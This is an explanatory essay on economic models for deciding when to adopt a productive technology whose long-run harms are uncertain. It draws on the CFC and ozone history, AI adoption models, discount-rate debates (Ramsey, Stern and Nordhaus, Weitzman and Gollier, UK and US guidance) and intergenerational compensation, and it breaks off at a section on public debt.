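# Deciding when to adopt a technology whose long-run damages are uncertain and may be irreversible

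## Setting out the choice between two technologies

Economists have built models for deciding whether, when and how widely to adopt a technology that is more productive than the alternative but may do lasting harm. Nobody knows at first whether the harm will occur, and by the time it becomes clear, it may be too late to abandon the technology or repair the damage. Much of the older work concerns pollution and climate change, and since 2023 several economists have applied the same reasoning to artificial intelligence.

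Here the *damaging technology* is the more productive option that may cause lasting harm, and the *safer technology* is the alternative without that harm. Climate economists call them "dirty" and "clean". A technology can be "damaging" in this sense and still turn out to be harmless.

### Refrigerants and AI

Early refrigerators ran on ammonia, methyl chloride or sulfur dioxide, all toxic, and methyl chloride leaks caused a series of fatal accidents in the 1920s. Thomas Midgley of General Motors first made chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in 1928 as a replacement. They did not burn or poison people, and they later made cheap air conditioning possible in cars, homes and offices. Elkins's *CFCs and their substitutes in stratospheric ozone depletion* reports peak production of more than a million metric tons. In 1974 the chemists F. Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina showed that ultraviolet light breaks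 CFCs apart high in the atmosphere and frees chlorine, some of which would destroy the ozone that shields life from that light. Joe Farman and his colleagues described the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985. Two years later 27 nations signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve production by 2000, and a 1990 amendment required them to end it completely by the same date.

From 1974 on, the case fits the models well, with CFCs as the damaging technology and their substitutes as the safer one. In 1928, however, CFCs were the safer technology, judged by the harms people then knew about. The substitutes have had a similar history. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) break down sooner than CFCs but still contain chlorine, while hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) contain no chlorine but are potent greenhouse gases. A technology is therefore safer only with respect to a particular harm, and a modeller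 who does not name that harm can easily label the wrong option as safer.

The standard reference for AI is Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), which models an economy of many sectors. Each sector can keep its old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster, works in every sector and may cause a disaster. The harms they consider include disinformation that damages democracy, mass unemployment and AI-aided cyberattacks. The safer technology in their model is whatever the sector used before, not a more careful kind of AI. They also assume that damage grows in proportion to the new technology's productivity, because misuse of a more capable system does more harm. CFCs differ in this respect, because a CFC molecule had the same properties in 1980 as in 1930.

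*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) uses a much smaller model, with only two periods and symbols for every quantity. The running example below keeps that structure but fills in illustrative numbers. Gans also notes that studies already show productivity gains from AI, particularly for less skilled and less experienced workers, while the harms are still conjecture. The evidence on CFCs was imbalanced in the same way for 46 years.

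### The planner and the planner's beliefs

The models begin with a *planner*, an imagined decision-maker who counts every benefit and harm to society. The planner's choice is a benchmark for the choices of real firms and governments, which differ because of *externalities*, the costs or benefits that fall on people other than the one who decides. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-made disinformation on social media, which may be disastrous for a democracy but profitable for the platform. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) also allows for a developer capturing an outsized share of the gains if the technology turns out well, which further makes the developer keener than the planner to go ahead.

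The planner compares options by *expected value*, the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Later outcomes count for less. The *discount factor* β is the value today of one unit next period, so with β = 0.9, a benefit of 1 next period counts as 0.9. Over long horizons, the choice of β can determine which technology the planner chooses, so it needs separate treatment.

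The probability that the technology is harmful is the planner's *belief*, μ. Before new evidence it is a *prior* belief, and after the evidence a *posterior* one. Bayes' rule connects them. Suppose that, if the technology is harmful, the harm would have shown itself by now with probability p, and that there are no false alarms. If harm has appeared, the belief jumps to 1. If it has not, the new belief is

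μ′ = μ(1 − p) / [μ(1 − p) + (1 − μ)].

With a prior of 0.2 and p = 0.5, the numerator is 0.1 and the denominator is 0.9, so a quiet period lowers the belief to about 0.11. If p = 1, a quiet period proves the technology safe. If p = 0, the belief stays at 0.2 however long the quiet period lasts, and this is the case people most often get wrong. Decades of trouble-free refrigerators were good evidence that CFCs did not poison households, but they were no evidence about the stratosphere, because damage there would not have shown up in households.

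A modeller can check the updating by confirming that the possible posteriors, weighted by their probabilities, average back to the prior. Here harm appears with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and the weighted average is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.11 ≈ 0.2, which matches the prior. If the average were below the prior, an error in the calculation would be making the technology look safer than the modeller's own assumptions imply.

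It also matters whose belief μ is. A model with a single μ assumes that developers and regulators agree about the risks. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) studies a case where they disagree and the regulator cannot observe what the developers expect. In that case, a tax equal to the expected harm does not produce the best outcome.

### Damage that stops and damage that stays

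Yearly damage lasts as long as people use the technology and ends when they stop. Acemoglu and Lensman work with damage of this kind, as does Gans. Accumulated damage comes from a stock that each year's use adds to and that decays at its own rate. Elkins gives atmospheric lifetimes of about 100 years for CFC-12 and about 12 years for its substitute, HCFC-22. If each gas decays at a constant rate, about 61% of a ton of CFC-12 is still in the air after 50 years, compared with less than 2% of a ton of HCFC-22.

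When harm comes from a stock of pollution that has built up over time, it continues after a ban, and a model that treats the stock as yearly damage will miss this. The ozone layer is an example. Concentrations of ozone-depleting chemicals in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000, thirteen years after the Montreal Protocol, and have since declined by about a third relative to their level before the ozone hole, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026) ranks that year's hole as the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. Unusual weather explains much of its size, and the 2025 hole was small, so a single year is weak evidence of the trend. But the weather could only have this effect because the chlorine was still there. In The Pulse of NH's *Ozone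 hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026), Paul Newman, who led NASA's ozone research team for many years, estimates that the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if the chemicals had been at their 2000 peak. Researchers now expect recovery by the 2070s, more than eighty years after the treaty.

### Three things people call irreversible

The word "irreversible" covers several different facts about a technology, and they do not all argue for the same decision.

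One kind of irreversible damage is harm that nobody can repair, such as a death, or that nobody can repair soon. The ozone layer can recover from thinning, but the recovery takes most of a century, which is too late for the people who live through it.

Adoption may also be impossible to reverse. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that once schools have adopted large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), it may be impossible to remove them, even if it becomes clear that they harm learning. In their model, each sector has a probability η of being unable to abandon the new technology when the disaster occurs. Gans considers only the two extremes, free exit and no exit. Koh and Sanguanmoo rule out exit by assuming that the scale of the technology can never fall.

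The CFC case shows why a model should separate how hard a technology is to give up (η) from how slowly its harm heals. Industry gave up most uses of CFCs, and found that water and diluted citric acid could replace them for cleaning circuit boards. So η was low, but the harm was very slow to heal. Industry's exit was also incomplete, because the treaty exempts ozone-depleting substances used as raw material for other chemicals. Its drafters assumed that only about 0.5% of that material would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) concludes that industrial emissions are slowing the recovery.

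Spending on the safer technology can also be irreversible, which is a reason to delay adopting it. *Uncertainty over Uncertainty in Environmental Policy Adoption* (2023) considers a planner who can pay a one-off, unrecoverable cost to cut emissions permanently. The planner has a reason to wait and learn more before spending the money, but the pollution stock keeps growing in the meantime. An argument for caution based on irreversibility is therefore incomplete until its author says what is irreversible, because caution about irreparable harm means using less of the damaging technology, while caution about sunk money can mean using it for longer.

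### A running example

In a two-period model, a planner chooses x, the share of the economy that adopts a new technology rather than a safer one. Full adoption brings a benefit of b = 1 per period, measured relative to the safer technology, whose value is set to 0. If the new technology is harmful, full adoption also causes damage of d = 4 per period. Benefit and damage are both proportional to x. The planner initially believes the new technology is harmful with probability μ = 0.2, and the discount factor is β = 0.9.

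| | Probability | Value per period at full adoption |
|---|---|---|
| The technology is harmless | 0.8 | 1 |
| The technology is harmful | 0.2 | 1 − 4 = −3 |
| Expected value | | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−3) = 0.2 |

A shorter calculation gives the same figure, b − μd = 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0.2. Since this is positive, a planner following the simple expected-value rule adopts the technology fully, because each extra unit of x adds the same expected gain. Over both periods, the plan is worth 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.38. The break-even belief is μ = b/d = 0.25, above which the planner would stay with the safer technology.

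A discovery can change the planner's decision only because d exceeds b. If b were larger, the planner would keep using the technology even after proof of harm.

The rule is weak because it treats the second period as a copy of the first, when the planner may know more by then and may or may not be able to act on it. If adopters can quit once harm appears, trying the technology is worth more than 0.38. If they cannot quit, and evidence would have come in without any adoption, waiting a period can be attractive even though each period taken alone shows a gain. Gans finds that a planner with the same b, d and μ can have reason to speed adoption up, slow it down or leave it unchanged, depending on whether adoption is reversible and on how harm is discovered. The simple rule gives the same recommendation regardless of these two factors, because neither appears in b − μd.

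### When the probability itself is in doubt

The example treats the figure of 0.2 as known. Economists speak of *risk* when the probabilities are known, as with dice, and of *ambiguity* when they are not. Suppose the experts will say only that μ lies between 0.1 and 0.4. The expected value of a period then lies between 0.6 and −0.6, and Bayes' rule cannot settle the matter without a prior. A planner can average over the range, which requires justifying the weights, or lean towards the worse end, which here means refusing the technology.

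*A Deep Learning Analysis of Climate Change, Innovation, and Uncertainty* (2023) applies the second approach to climate change. Its planner distrusts the available models and so bases decisions on probabilities shifted from the baseline towards bad outcomes. This strengthens the case for moving from dirty to green capital. More surprisingly, the planner sharply lowers the odds of a technological breakthrough arriving in time but only slightly changes the odds of a jump in climate damage.

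### What any such model must state

Somebody chose each of the inputs so far. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) gives reasons to expect problems with several of them at once: little is known about emerging technologies early on, the technologies keep changing, their extreme outcomes may be very bad or very good, and people may respond to a rule by evading it. Koh and Sanguanmoo mention another input that modellers often leave out, the chance that society finds a remedy that makes a harmful technology harmless.

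An input left out of a model still gets a default value, often zero, which nobody has argued for. Anyone checking a published model against the list below should first translate its symbols, since Gans uses δ for the discount factor while Acemoglu and Lensman use it for damage.

| Input | What the modeller must state | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| The comparison | Which harm is at issue, and what the safer technology is | A new technology against staying with the safer one |
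| Benefit, b | Its size relative to the safer technology, and whether it grows | 1 per period, constant |
| Damage, d | Its size; yearly or accumulated; whether it rises with use and with capability; whether remedies may reduce it | 4 per period, yearly, in proportion to use, no remedy |
| Extreme outcomes | One level of damage, or a whole distribution with a tail | One level |
| Belief, μ | Whose belief it is, what it rests on, and whether it is one number or a range | The planner's, 0.2, taken as known |
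| Discount factor, β | Its value and the reason for it | 0.9 |
| Attitude to risk | Whether a large loss weighs more than its expected value | It does not |
| Irreversibility | Whether anyone can repair the harm, leave the technology (η), or recover money put into the safer option | No lasting harm, no sunk money, η still open |
| Discovery | Whether harm comes to light with time, in tests or only through use, and with what probability | Still open |
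| The decision-maker | Who chooses, and how much of the benefit and harm falls on them | The planner, all of it |
| Reactions | How firms and users respond to a rule | None |

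## Choosing a discount rate for distant damage

In the running example, the benefit and the damage fall in the same period, so the discount factor changes the size of the total but not its sign. Lasting harm usually comes later than the benefits, as it did with CFCs. A planner then has to decide how much a loss in 50 or 100 years counts against a gain today, and a difference of one or two percentage points in the annual discount rate can determine whether adopting the technology is worthwhile.

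All the calculations below use continuous compounding, so at an annual discount rate r, one unit t years from now is worth e^(−rt) today. A discount factor β can be converted to r only if the length of a period is known. A β of 0.9 means a rate of about 10.5% a year if a period is one year, but only about 1% if it is a decade. Copying β = 0.9 from a published model without checking the period length can therefore make the annual rate wrong by a factor of ten.

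### The Ramsey rule

The usual starting point is a rule that goes back to Frank Ramsey's 1928 paper on saving. If a planner gives up one unit of consumption today and invests it at rate r, people get e^(rt) units in t years. Three things determine whether the exchange is worthwhile.

People will probably be richer by then, and an extra unit does less for a rich person than for a poor one. Economists commonly assume that the value of an extra unit to someone who consumes c is proportional to c^(−γ). With γ = 1, a person who consumes twice as much gets half as much from an extra unit, and with γ = 2 a quarter as much. If consumption grows at a rate g, an extra unit in t years is worth e^(−γgt) times what it is worth now. The planner may also count later welfare for less simply because it is later, which multiplies the result by e^(−ρt). The investment breaks even when

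e^(rt) × e^(−ρt) × e^(−γgt) = 1,

which gives the *Ramsey rule*, r = ρ + γg.

In the formula r = ρ + γg for the discount rate, pure time preference, ρ, is either a moral judgement about later welfare or a description of people's impatience. The wealth effect, γg, depends on a forecast of how much richer people will be and a view about how much less they would then need an extra unit of consumption, so it requires no such judgement about time. If people are expected to become poorer, g is negative and the wealth effect lowers the discount rate. With ρ = 0.5%, γ = 1.25 and consumption shrinking by 1% a year, r is −0.75%, so a future loss counts for more than the same loss today.

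### Stern against Nordhaus

The climate economists Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus made the rule famous by putting different numbers into it. Stern led a review of climate change for the British government in 2006 and called for large and early cuts in emissions. Nordhaus, a Yale economist who built one of the first models linking the climate and the economy, favoured a slower start.

| | ρ | γ | g | r | A loss of $1 trillion in 100 years, valued today |
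|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $247 billion |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | $4 billion |

The same loss counts for about 60 times as much using Stern's figures. The wealth effect accounts for 2.7 of the 4.1 percentage points between the two discount rates and ρ for only 1.4, though people often describe the disagreement as one about ρ.

Stern argues on ethical grounds that a person's welfare matters equally whenever that person is born, and that the only good reason for a positive ρ is the chance that nobody will be alive to suffer the loss. He sets ρ at 0.1% a year to reflect that chance, which implies a probability of nearly 10% that humanity dies out within a century.

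The economist Partha Dasgupta objected that nobody saves as much as Stern's parameters imply. In an economy where investment earns 4% a year and technology does not improve, the Ramsey rule with those parameters implies growth of (4 − 0.1)/1 = 3.9% a year. To grow that fast, people would have to save 97.5% of their income. With γ = 2 they would have to save about 49%, so the objection is stronger against Stern's γ than against his ρ. Stern's defenders could answer that real economies grow partly through better technology, which requires much less saving.

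Nordhaus imagined a small flaw in the climate that reduces consumption by 0.1% every year, forever, starting in 2200. On Stern's parameters, people today should give up more than half of one year's world consumption to remove it. That looks absurd, but at ρ = 0.1% the sum covers roughly a thousand years of losses, and it is less clear that losses over such a long period should count for little.

Nordhaus started from the returns that investments earn. If society can earn 5.5% elsewhere, spending money to prevent damage at a return of 1.4% leaves later generations poorer than investing it at the higher rate would. About $4 billion invested at 5.5% would grow enough in a century to cover the trillion-dollar loss. He therefore chose ρ and γ so that the model's interest rate matched observed returns.

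The argument works only if somebody makes the investment, leaves it alone for a hundred years and gives the proceeds to the people harmed. Money must also be able to compensate for the harm, which it cannot do for every kind of damage. Another objection is that market returns reflect how living people trade off their own consumption, and people not yet born have no part in those decisions. A discount rate based on market returns also depends on which market is used. The 5.5% figure is a return on risky capital, whereas *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), a study the British Treasury commissioned, reports that inflation-protected British government bonds yielded between 1.7% and 2.2% in June 2026, depending on maturity.

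The discount rate depends on whether prevention yields most when society is poor or when it is rich. Freeman and Groom argue that projects yielding most in bad times, such as pandemic preparedness, deserve a lower rate than ordinary projects, because an extra pound is worth most when society is poor. They recommend 1.5% for these projects and 3% for the rest. A safer technology that prevents economic collapse would qualify for the lower rate. But if damage grows with productivity, as Acemoglu and Lensman assume for AI, the largest losses may fall in the richest futures, which favours a higher rate. Stern and Nordhaus's dispute over ρ, the pure rate of time preference, does not bear on whether losses fall in rich or poor futures.

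### Why doubt about the rate lowers it

Martin Weitzman, a Harvard economist, showed in 1998 that over long horizons, a planner who cannot choose between the two camps should average their discount factors rather than their discount rates, because the factors multiply the future loss.

Suppose the right rate is either 1% or 7% for all future years, with equal probability. Over 200 years, the discount factor is 0.135 at 1% and less than one in a million at 7%. The average is 0.068, almost all of it from the low rate, which is equivalent to discounting at a constant 1.35%. Over 10 years, both rates contribute substantially to the average, and the equivalent constant rate is 3.6%.

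The economist Christian Gollier pointed out in 2004 that the same reasoning seems to prove the opposite. The planner can carry today's cost forward and compare it with the loss at the later date, instead of discounting the loss back to the present. This means averaging e^(rt) rather than e^(−rt), so the high rate dominates the average.

| Horizon | Effective rate, averaging present values (Weitzman) | Effective rate, averaging future values (Gollier) |
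|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 3.6% | 4.4% |
| 50 years | 2.3% | 5.7% |
| 100 years | 1.7% | 6.3% |
| 200 years | 1.35% | 6.65% |

The two calculations lead to opposite decisions at 200 years, though both seem correct. Gollier and Weitzman resolved the conflict in a joint paper in 2010. Each method had added up money across different futures without accounting for how much it is worth to the people living in them. In the 7% future, a unit invested today grows into a vast sum, but the people who receive it are so much richer that they get little from each extra unit. With γ = 1, these two effects cancel exactly, so the invested unit adds the same welfare in either future. But a fixed loss reduces welfare much more in the 1% future, where people are poorer. Once the planner weights money by its worth to those who have it, both methods give Weitzman's figures. For other values of γ, the probabilities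 need adjusting, but the effective rate still falls towards the lowest possible one.

The effective discount rate declines over longer horizons only if the uncertainty is persistent. If the rate were drawn afresh each year from 1% and 7%, high and low years would offset each other and the effective rate would stay at about 3.96% at every horizon. Using British data from 1830 to 2025, Freeman and Groom find that ordinary swings in consumption growth are too small and too brief to make the rate decline much. Only uncertainty about which long-run growth regime the country will be in produces a substantial decline, which they estimate at 0.75 percentage points over a hundred years. Weitzman's formula is also hard to apply if the 1% and the 7% come from two people with different moral views, because no future event will show which of them was right.

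### What experts recommend and governments require

*Discounting Disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) surveyed more than 200 experts on the long-run, risk-free discount rate for public projects. Their recommendations ranged from 0% to 10%, with a mean of 2.27% and a median of 2%. More than three-quarters of the experts found the median acceptable, and over 90% would accept some rate between 1% and 3%. Stern's 1.4% is within that range and Nordhaus's 5.5% is well above it, although the comparison is slightly unfair because Nordhaus's figure includes a return for risk.

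Most of the experts did not use the simple Ramsey rule to reach their answer. This makes their consensus fragile, because they agreed on a rate but not on what should change it. If growth doubled, an economist who had derived 2% from the rule's growth term, γg, would raise the rate at once, while one who had taken it from bond yields would wait for the yields to move.

The United States has changed its official discount rates twice since 2023. That year, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) revised Circular A-4, its guidance on analysing regulations, to replace the rates of 3% for effects on consumption and 7% for effects on investment with a uniform 2%. President Trump's Executive Order 14192 revoked the new circular and reinstated the 2003 version, including the 3% and 7% rates, according to EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*.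 A loss of $1 trillion in a hundred years is worth $135 billion today at 2%, $50 billion at 3% and less than $1 billion at 7%.

Economists disagreed about the 2023 change. Resources for the Future's *Circular A-4* defends it as a response to lower market interest rates and newer research. *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4*, written by one of the nine official reviewers, reports that most of the nine thought fundamental parts of the new approach to discounting ill-advised. An analyst looking for the current American rate can also mistake a memorandum from OMB (2026) for the relevant guidance. It sets out new discount rates for the calendar year, but they are for leasing decisions and cost-effectiveness studies, and OMB states that they do not apply to regulatory analysis or to the benefit-cost analysis of public investment.

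Britain built its old headline discount rate of 3.5% from the Ramsey rule plus one percentage point for catastrophic risk. Freeman and Groom recommended changing most of its components. They found the growth figure, which covered 1949 to 1999, out of date, and they subtracted half a percentage point because the prospect of rare economic disasters makes safe savings more valuable.

| | Britain before October 2026 | Freeman and Groom's recommendation |
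|---|---|---|
| ρ | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| γ | 1 | 1.25 |
| g | 2% | 1.5% |
| Adjustment for rare disasters | none | −0.5% |
| Risk-free rate | 2.5% | 1.875%, set at 2% after comparison with bond yields, surveys and foreign practice |
| Addition for risk | 1% | 1% |
| Rate for the first 30 years | 3.5% | 3% |
| Years 31 to 75 | 3% | 2.5% |
| Later years | 2.5% | 2.25%, with a full welfare analysis beyond 125 years |

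The Treasury adopted the 3% headline rate and, on 28 October 2026, changed *The Green Book*, the manual that departments must follow when they propose significant spending. University of York (2026) reports that ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, and will review the rate every five years. The review's full recommended schedule would raise today's value of a trillion-pound loss in a hundred years from about £49 billion to about £75 billion.

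Parashuraman reported for Reuters in September 2026 that the government's reason for cutting the discount rate was to give transport, housing and social infrastructure a "fairer hearing". The review's reasons concern growth, curvature and risk, and they would hold even if the government did not want to build anything. A modeller should be wary of choosing a rate because of the projects that would be approved under it.

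### Fast growth, and why lives need separate treatment

Some economists think AI could raise growth far above the 1% to 2% a year used to set official discount rates. Under the Ramsey rule, such growth would make r much higher. With the review's ρ = 0.5% and γ = 1.25, and without its disaster adjustment, r is about 2.4% when growth is 1.5% and 13% when growth is 10%. A $1 trillion loss in 30 years has a present value of $490 billion at the first rate and $20 billion at the second.

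Discounting future losses because people will be richer makes sense for ordinary goods, but not for deaths. After 30 years of 10% growth, people would be about twenty times as rich, and losing a trillion dollars' worth of cars and furniture would matter much less to them. But they would not value staying alive only a twentieth as much. They would probably value it more in money terms, because they would have more to lose and more to spend on safety.

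Suppose a technology would cause a million deaths in 30 years. A modeller who applies the 13% rate directly to the number of deaths counts them as about 20,000 deaths today. If instead the money value of avoiding a death rises with income, at 10% a year, the net rate is 3% and the million deaths count as about 407,000. If it rises at γg, or 12.5% a year, the wealth effect cancels out, leaving only ρ, and they count as about 861,000. The growth rate of this value matters as much here as the discount rate, and economists have only rough estimates of it.

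Analysts can correct for the rising value of health in two equivalent ways, by discounting it at a lower rate or by increasing its money value over time. The British Treasury used to take the first approach, discounting health benefits at 1.5% rather than 3.5% because it held that the 2% wealth effect did not apply to them. Freeman and Groom prefer to discount everything at one rate and raise the money value of health by about 2% a year. They treat environmental goods similarly because people pay more for scarce nature as they get richer. Either method is sound, but a model that uses both makes the correction twice. The same choice arises in models that use life-years to compare arrival dates for AI.

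Adopting a transformative technology changes g and therefore r, so no single rate can be used to compare adopting with not adopting. Freeman and Groom advise against using a standard rate for projects that may alter the growth of the whole economy. The alternative is to work out consumption with and without the technology, convert it into welfare using γ, discount the welfare at ρ alone and compare the totals. This takes more work, but it avoids giving extra consumption the same value in a rich future as in a poor one.

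### What interest rates reveal about expectations of AI

Investors' expectations of growth should also affect interest rates. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), Chow, Halperin and Mazlish use this to test whether investors expect transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to speed up growth dramatically or to end it. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save and more reason to borrow against their future income, so lenders can charge more. People who fear that AI will kill everyone also have less reason to save. The three economists therefore argue that either expectation should move asset prices and raise real interest rates.

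Long-term real rates were low when they wrote, which they said could mean either that transformative AI is unlikely within 30 to 50 years or that markets are badly underestimating how soon it will come. British yields of about 2% in June 2026 are still close to what ordinary growth would produce. With the review's parameters, including its disaster adjustment, a 2% yield corresponds to expected growth of 1.6% a year.

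Long-term real yields are not a very sensitive test of whether investors expect transformative AI, for the same reason that Weitzman's effective rate falls. Suppose the real rate would be 2% without transformative AI, and investors see a 30% chance that it arrives in ten years and raises the rate to 13% from then on. A 30-year bond gets most of its value from the futures where AI does not arrive, so its yield rises only to 3.0%. At a 90% chance, the yield would be 7.4%. A 10% chance that nobody will be alive to collect would also have little effect, adding only about 0.35 percentage points to a 30-year yield. Yields near 2% are therefore strong evidence that investors do not think transformative AI is nearly certain to arrive soon, but much weaker evidence about whether they give it a 20% chance.

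Other factors can easily hide a one-point change. Freeman and Groom note that central bank bond-buying helped cause a large gap in recent years between British real yields and the official risk-free rate.

The link between growth and interest rates is also disputed. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that the effect depends on the kind of growth. If AI mainly brought new products that people badly wanted to buy, extra money might keep more of its value than the Ramsey rule assumes, and rates would rise less. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models a mechanism that would push rates up. Automation moves income from workers to whoever controls the AI systems, and each household's share of control depends on its wealth when AI arrives. In the model, competition for that wealth raises one-year interest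 rates to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without it. If Maresca is right, low rates are stronger evidence that investors do not expect transformative AI soon.

Market interest rates show only what investors appear to expect, not when the technology will arrive. A planner who expects AI to bring 10% growth should not discount at a 2% market rate, because the investors behind that rate evidently don't expect such growth.

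### When the rate alone decides

A small change to the running example shows how to find out whether a conclusion rests on the discount rate. Keep b = 1, d = 4 and μ = 0.2, but separate the benefit from the damage in time. The new technology brings a benefit of 1 a year for 30 years and then becomes obsolete. If it is harmful, damage of 4 a year begins in year 30 and never stops. The expected damage is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 a year from then on. The present value of adopting is

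(1 − e^(−30r))/r − 0.8 × e^(−30r)/r.

| Rate | Benefit | Expected damage | Net value | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4% (Stern) | 24.5 | 37.5 | −13.0 | Stay with the safer technology |
| 2% (expert median) | 22.6 | 22.0 | 0.6 | Adopt, barely |
| 3% (Britain; US consumption rate) | 19.8 | 10.8 | 8.9 | Adopt |
| 5.5% (Nordhaus) | 14.7 | 2.8 | 11.9 | Adopt |
| 7% (US investment rate) | 12.5 | 1.4 | 11.1 | Adopt |

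The figures are rounded. Only the discount rate differs between rows, and the decision changes at a rate of 1.96%. Uncertainty about the rate can also change the decision. If r is equally likely to be 1% or 7%, a planner who discounts at the average of 4% gets a net value of 11.4 and adopts the technology. A planner who correctly averages the present values at the two rates gets −11.1 and does not adopt it.

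If changing the discount rate r reverses the recommendation, the case for adoption depends largely on the choice of r, though the reversal does not show which rate is right. The modeller should justify the chosen rate and report the break-even rate beside the result. A reversal is also a reason to check for mistakes. One common mistake, which Freeman and Groom found in some British departments, is to assume one growth rate for the benefits and another in the Ramsey rule. Another is to add a chance of catastrophe to r when the model already includes it as a hazard. The most damaging is to raise r because the future harm is uncertain. Adding two percentage points to r cuts the present value of a loss a century away by a factor of more than seven, so a modeller who meant to be cautious gives the harm much less weight.

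Freeman and Groom would remove this kind of sensitivity test from official British guidance. They argue that a government comparing hundreds of road schemes needs one rate, and that officials can discuss fairness between generations separately by looking at the undiscounted costs and benefits year by year. That is reasonable for roads, where the rate mostly affects the ranking of similar projects, but it is a poor rule for a technology with thirty years of benefits and permanent damage. Freeman and Groom concede this when they advise replacing the standard rate with a full welfare analysis for transformational projects.

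## Accounting for harm that falls on later generations

The discounting calculations add up gains and losses as if one person received them all. With lasting damage, the people who gain from adoption may be dead when the harm occurs. Suppose adoption gives people today a benefit of 1 unit and causes a loss of 3 units to people alive in 60 years. Discounted at 4% a year, the loss has a present value of 3 × e^(−0.04 × 60) = 0.27, which leaves a net gain of 0.73. But nobody receives this net gain, because the benefit and the loss go to different people.

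Economists call harm that falls on later generations an *intergenerational externality*. When a factory pollutes a river, the people downstream can sue the owner, vote for a ban or pay the factory to stop. People who are not yet born can do none of these things, so the living adopt the technology and pay them nothing. If future people could bargain, and money earned 4%, they would offer at most 0.27 today to prevent adoption, which is too little to persuade the living, who gain 1 from it. If future people instead had a right to be free of the damage, the living would have to pay them at least 0.27 for their consent. The technology is adopted under either bargain, but only the second compensates the victims.

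### A model with overlapping generations

An *overlapping-generations model* replaces the single long-lived planner with people who live for two periods, so a young and an old generation are alive at any time. John and Pecchenino (1994) use one in *An Overlapping Generations Model of Growth and the Environment* to study environmental quality, which outlasts the people who pay for it. They suggest the inverse of the concentration of CFCs in the atmosphere as one measure of quality.

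In the model, a young person earns a wage and divides it between savings, s, and environmental upkeep, m. In old age the same person consumes the savings with interest, c = (1 + R)s, where R is the return over a whole generation. Quality E then changes according to

E′ = (1 − k)E − hc + qm,

where k is the share of any improvement that fades each period, h is the damage from each unit that the old consume, and q is the improvement from each unit of upkeep. (John and Pecchenino use other letters.) A government that holds office for one period taxes the young to provide exactly the upkeep they jointly want. This removes free-riding within a generation, so any failure that remains is between generations.

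Someone who moves one unit from savings to upkeep gives up 1 + R units of consumption in old age and gains q units of environmental quality. People therefore stop paying for more upkeep once another unit of quality is worth only (1 + R)/q units of that consumption to them. They ignore the improvement's benefit to people born later and the damage their own consumption in old age does to those people. John and Pecchenino's planner counts both effects and treats all generations alike.

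Suppose capital earns 2% a year over 35 years, so that R is about 1. Suppose also that half of any improvement fades each period, and that h and q are both 1.

| Who decides | Upkeep stops when another unit of quality is worth | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The living, for themselves | (1 + R)/q | 2 |
| A planner who discounts at the market return | (R + k)/(h + q) | 0.75 |
| John and Pecchenino's planner, who does not discount | k/(h + q) | 0.25 |

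Even a planner who discounts later generations at the market return would spend more on upkeep than the living choose to. John and Pecchenino do not consider this case, but it separates the externality from the dispute over discounting. For a damaging technology, "upkeep" includes the output people give up by using the safer technology instead.

A poor generation that inherits a good environment may spend nothing on maintaining it. Output then grows while environmental quality falls, and each generation can be worse off than the last. The living can also spend too much on maintenance, but in this model only if capital earns a negative return.

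The result depends on assuming that people care nothing for their descendants. Parents who do care would spend more. Better government does not help by itself if each government serves only the people alive during its term. *Short-lived agents and the long-lived environment* (John, Pecchenino and colleagues, 1995) finds that such governments choose the best policies for their own constituents but miss the effects that outlast those constituents.

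### Compensation through a fund

The living could put 0.27 into a fund today, keep the other 0.73, and let the fund grow at 4% until it can pay the victims 3 units in 60 years. Every generation would then be at least as well off as without the technology. If the fund grew at only 2%, roughly the British bond yield, it would have to start at 0.90. Below 1.83%, it would cost more than the whole benefit of adoption.

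Adoption passes the usual cost-benefit test if the winners *could* compensate the losers, whether or not anyone sets up a fund to do so. But for nobody to be worse off, somebody must actually maintain the fund, as with the century-long investment in Nordhaus's argument. After 30 years it would hold about 0.90 units, and the people then in charge would neither have made the promise nor expect to suffer the damage. If they spent half of it, the victims would eventually receive 1.5 units instead of 3.

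A compensation fund may not pay out in full, and even full payment does little for someone the technology has killed. A model that reports only a net present value does not show either problem, because the figure is 0.73 with or without the fund. The omission becomes visible when the modeller lists each generation's gain or loss separately.

The fund must hold the full 0.27 even if the technology has only a 0.2 probability of being harmful. If it held only the expected amount, 0.2 × 0.27, or about 0.05, that sum would grow to 0.6, while the victims would lose 3 if the harm occurred. An insurer can charge each customer just the expected loss because it pools many separate risks, but a worldwide harm is a single risk. If the technology proves harmless, later generations get a windfall.

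### Paying for prevention with public debt

When prevention is expensive now but benefits people later, a government can borrow to compensate people alive today and leave later taxpayers to repay the debt.

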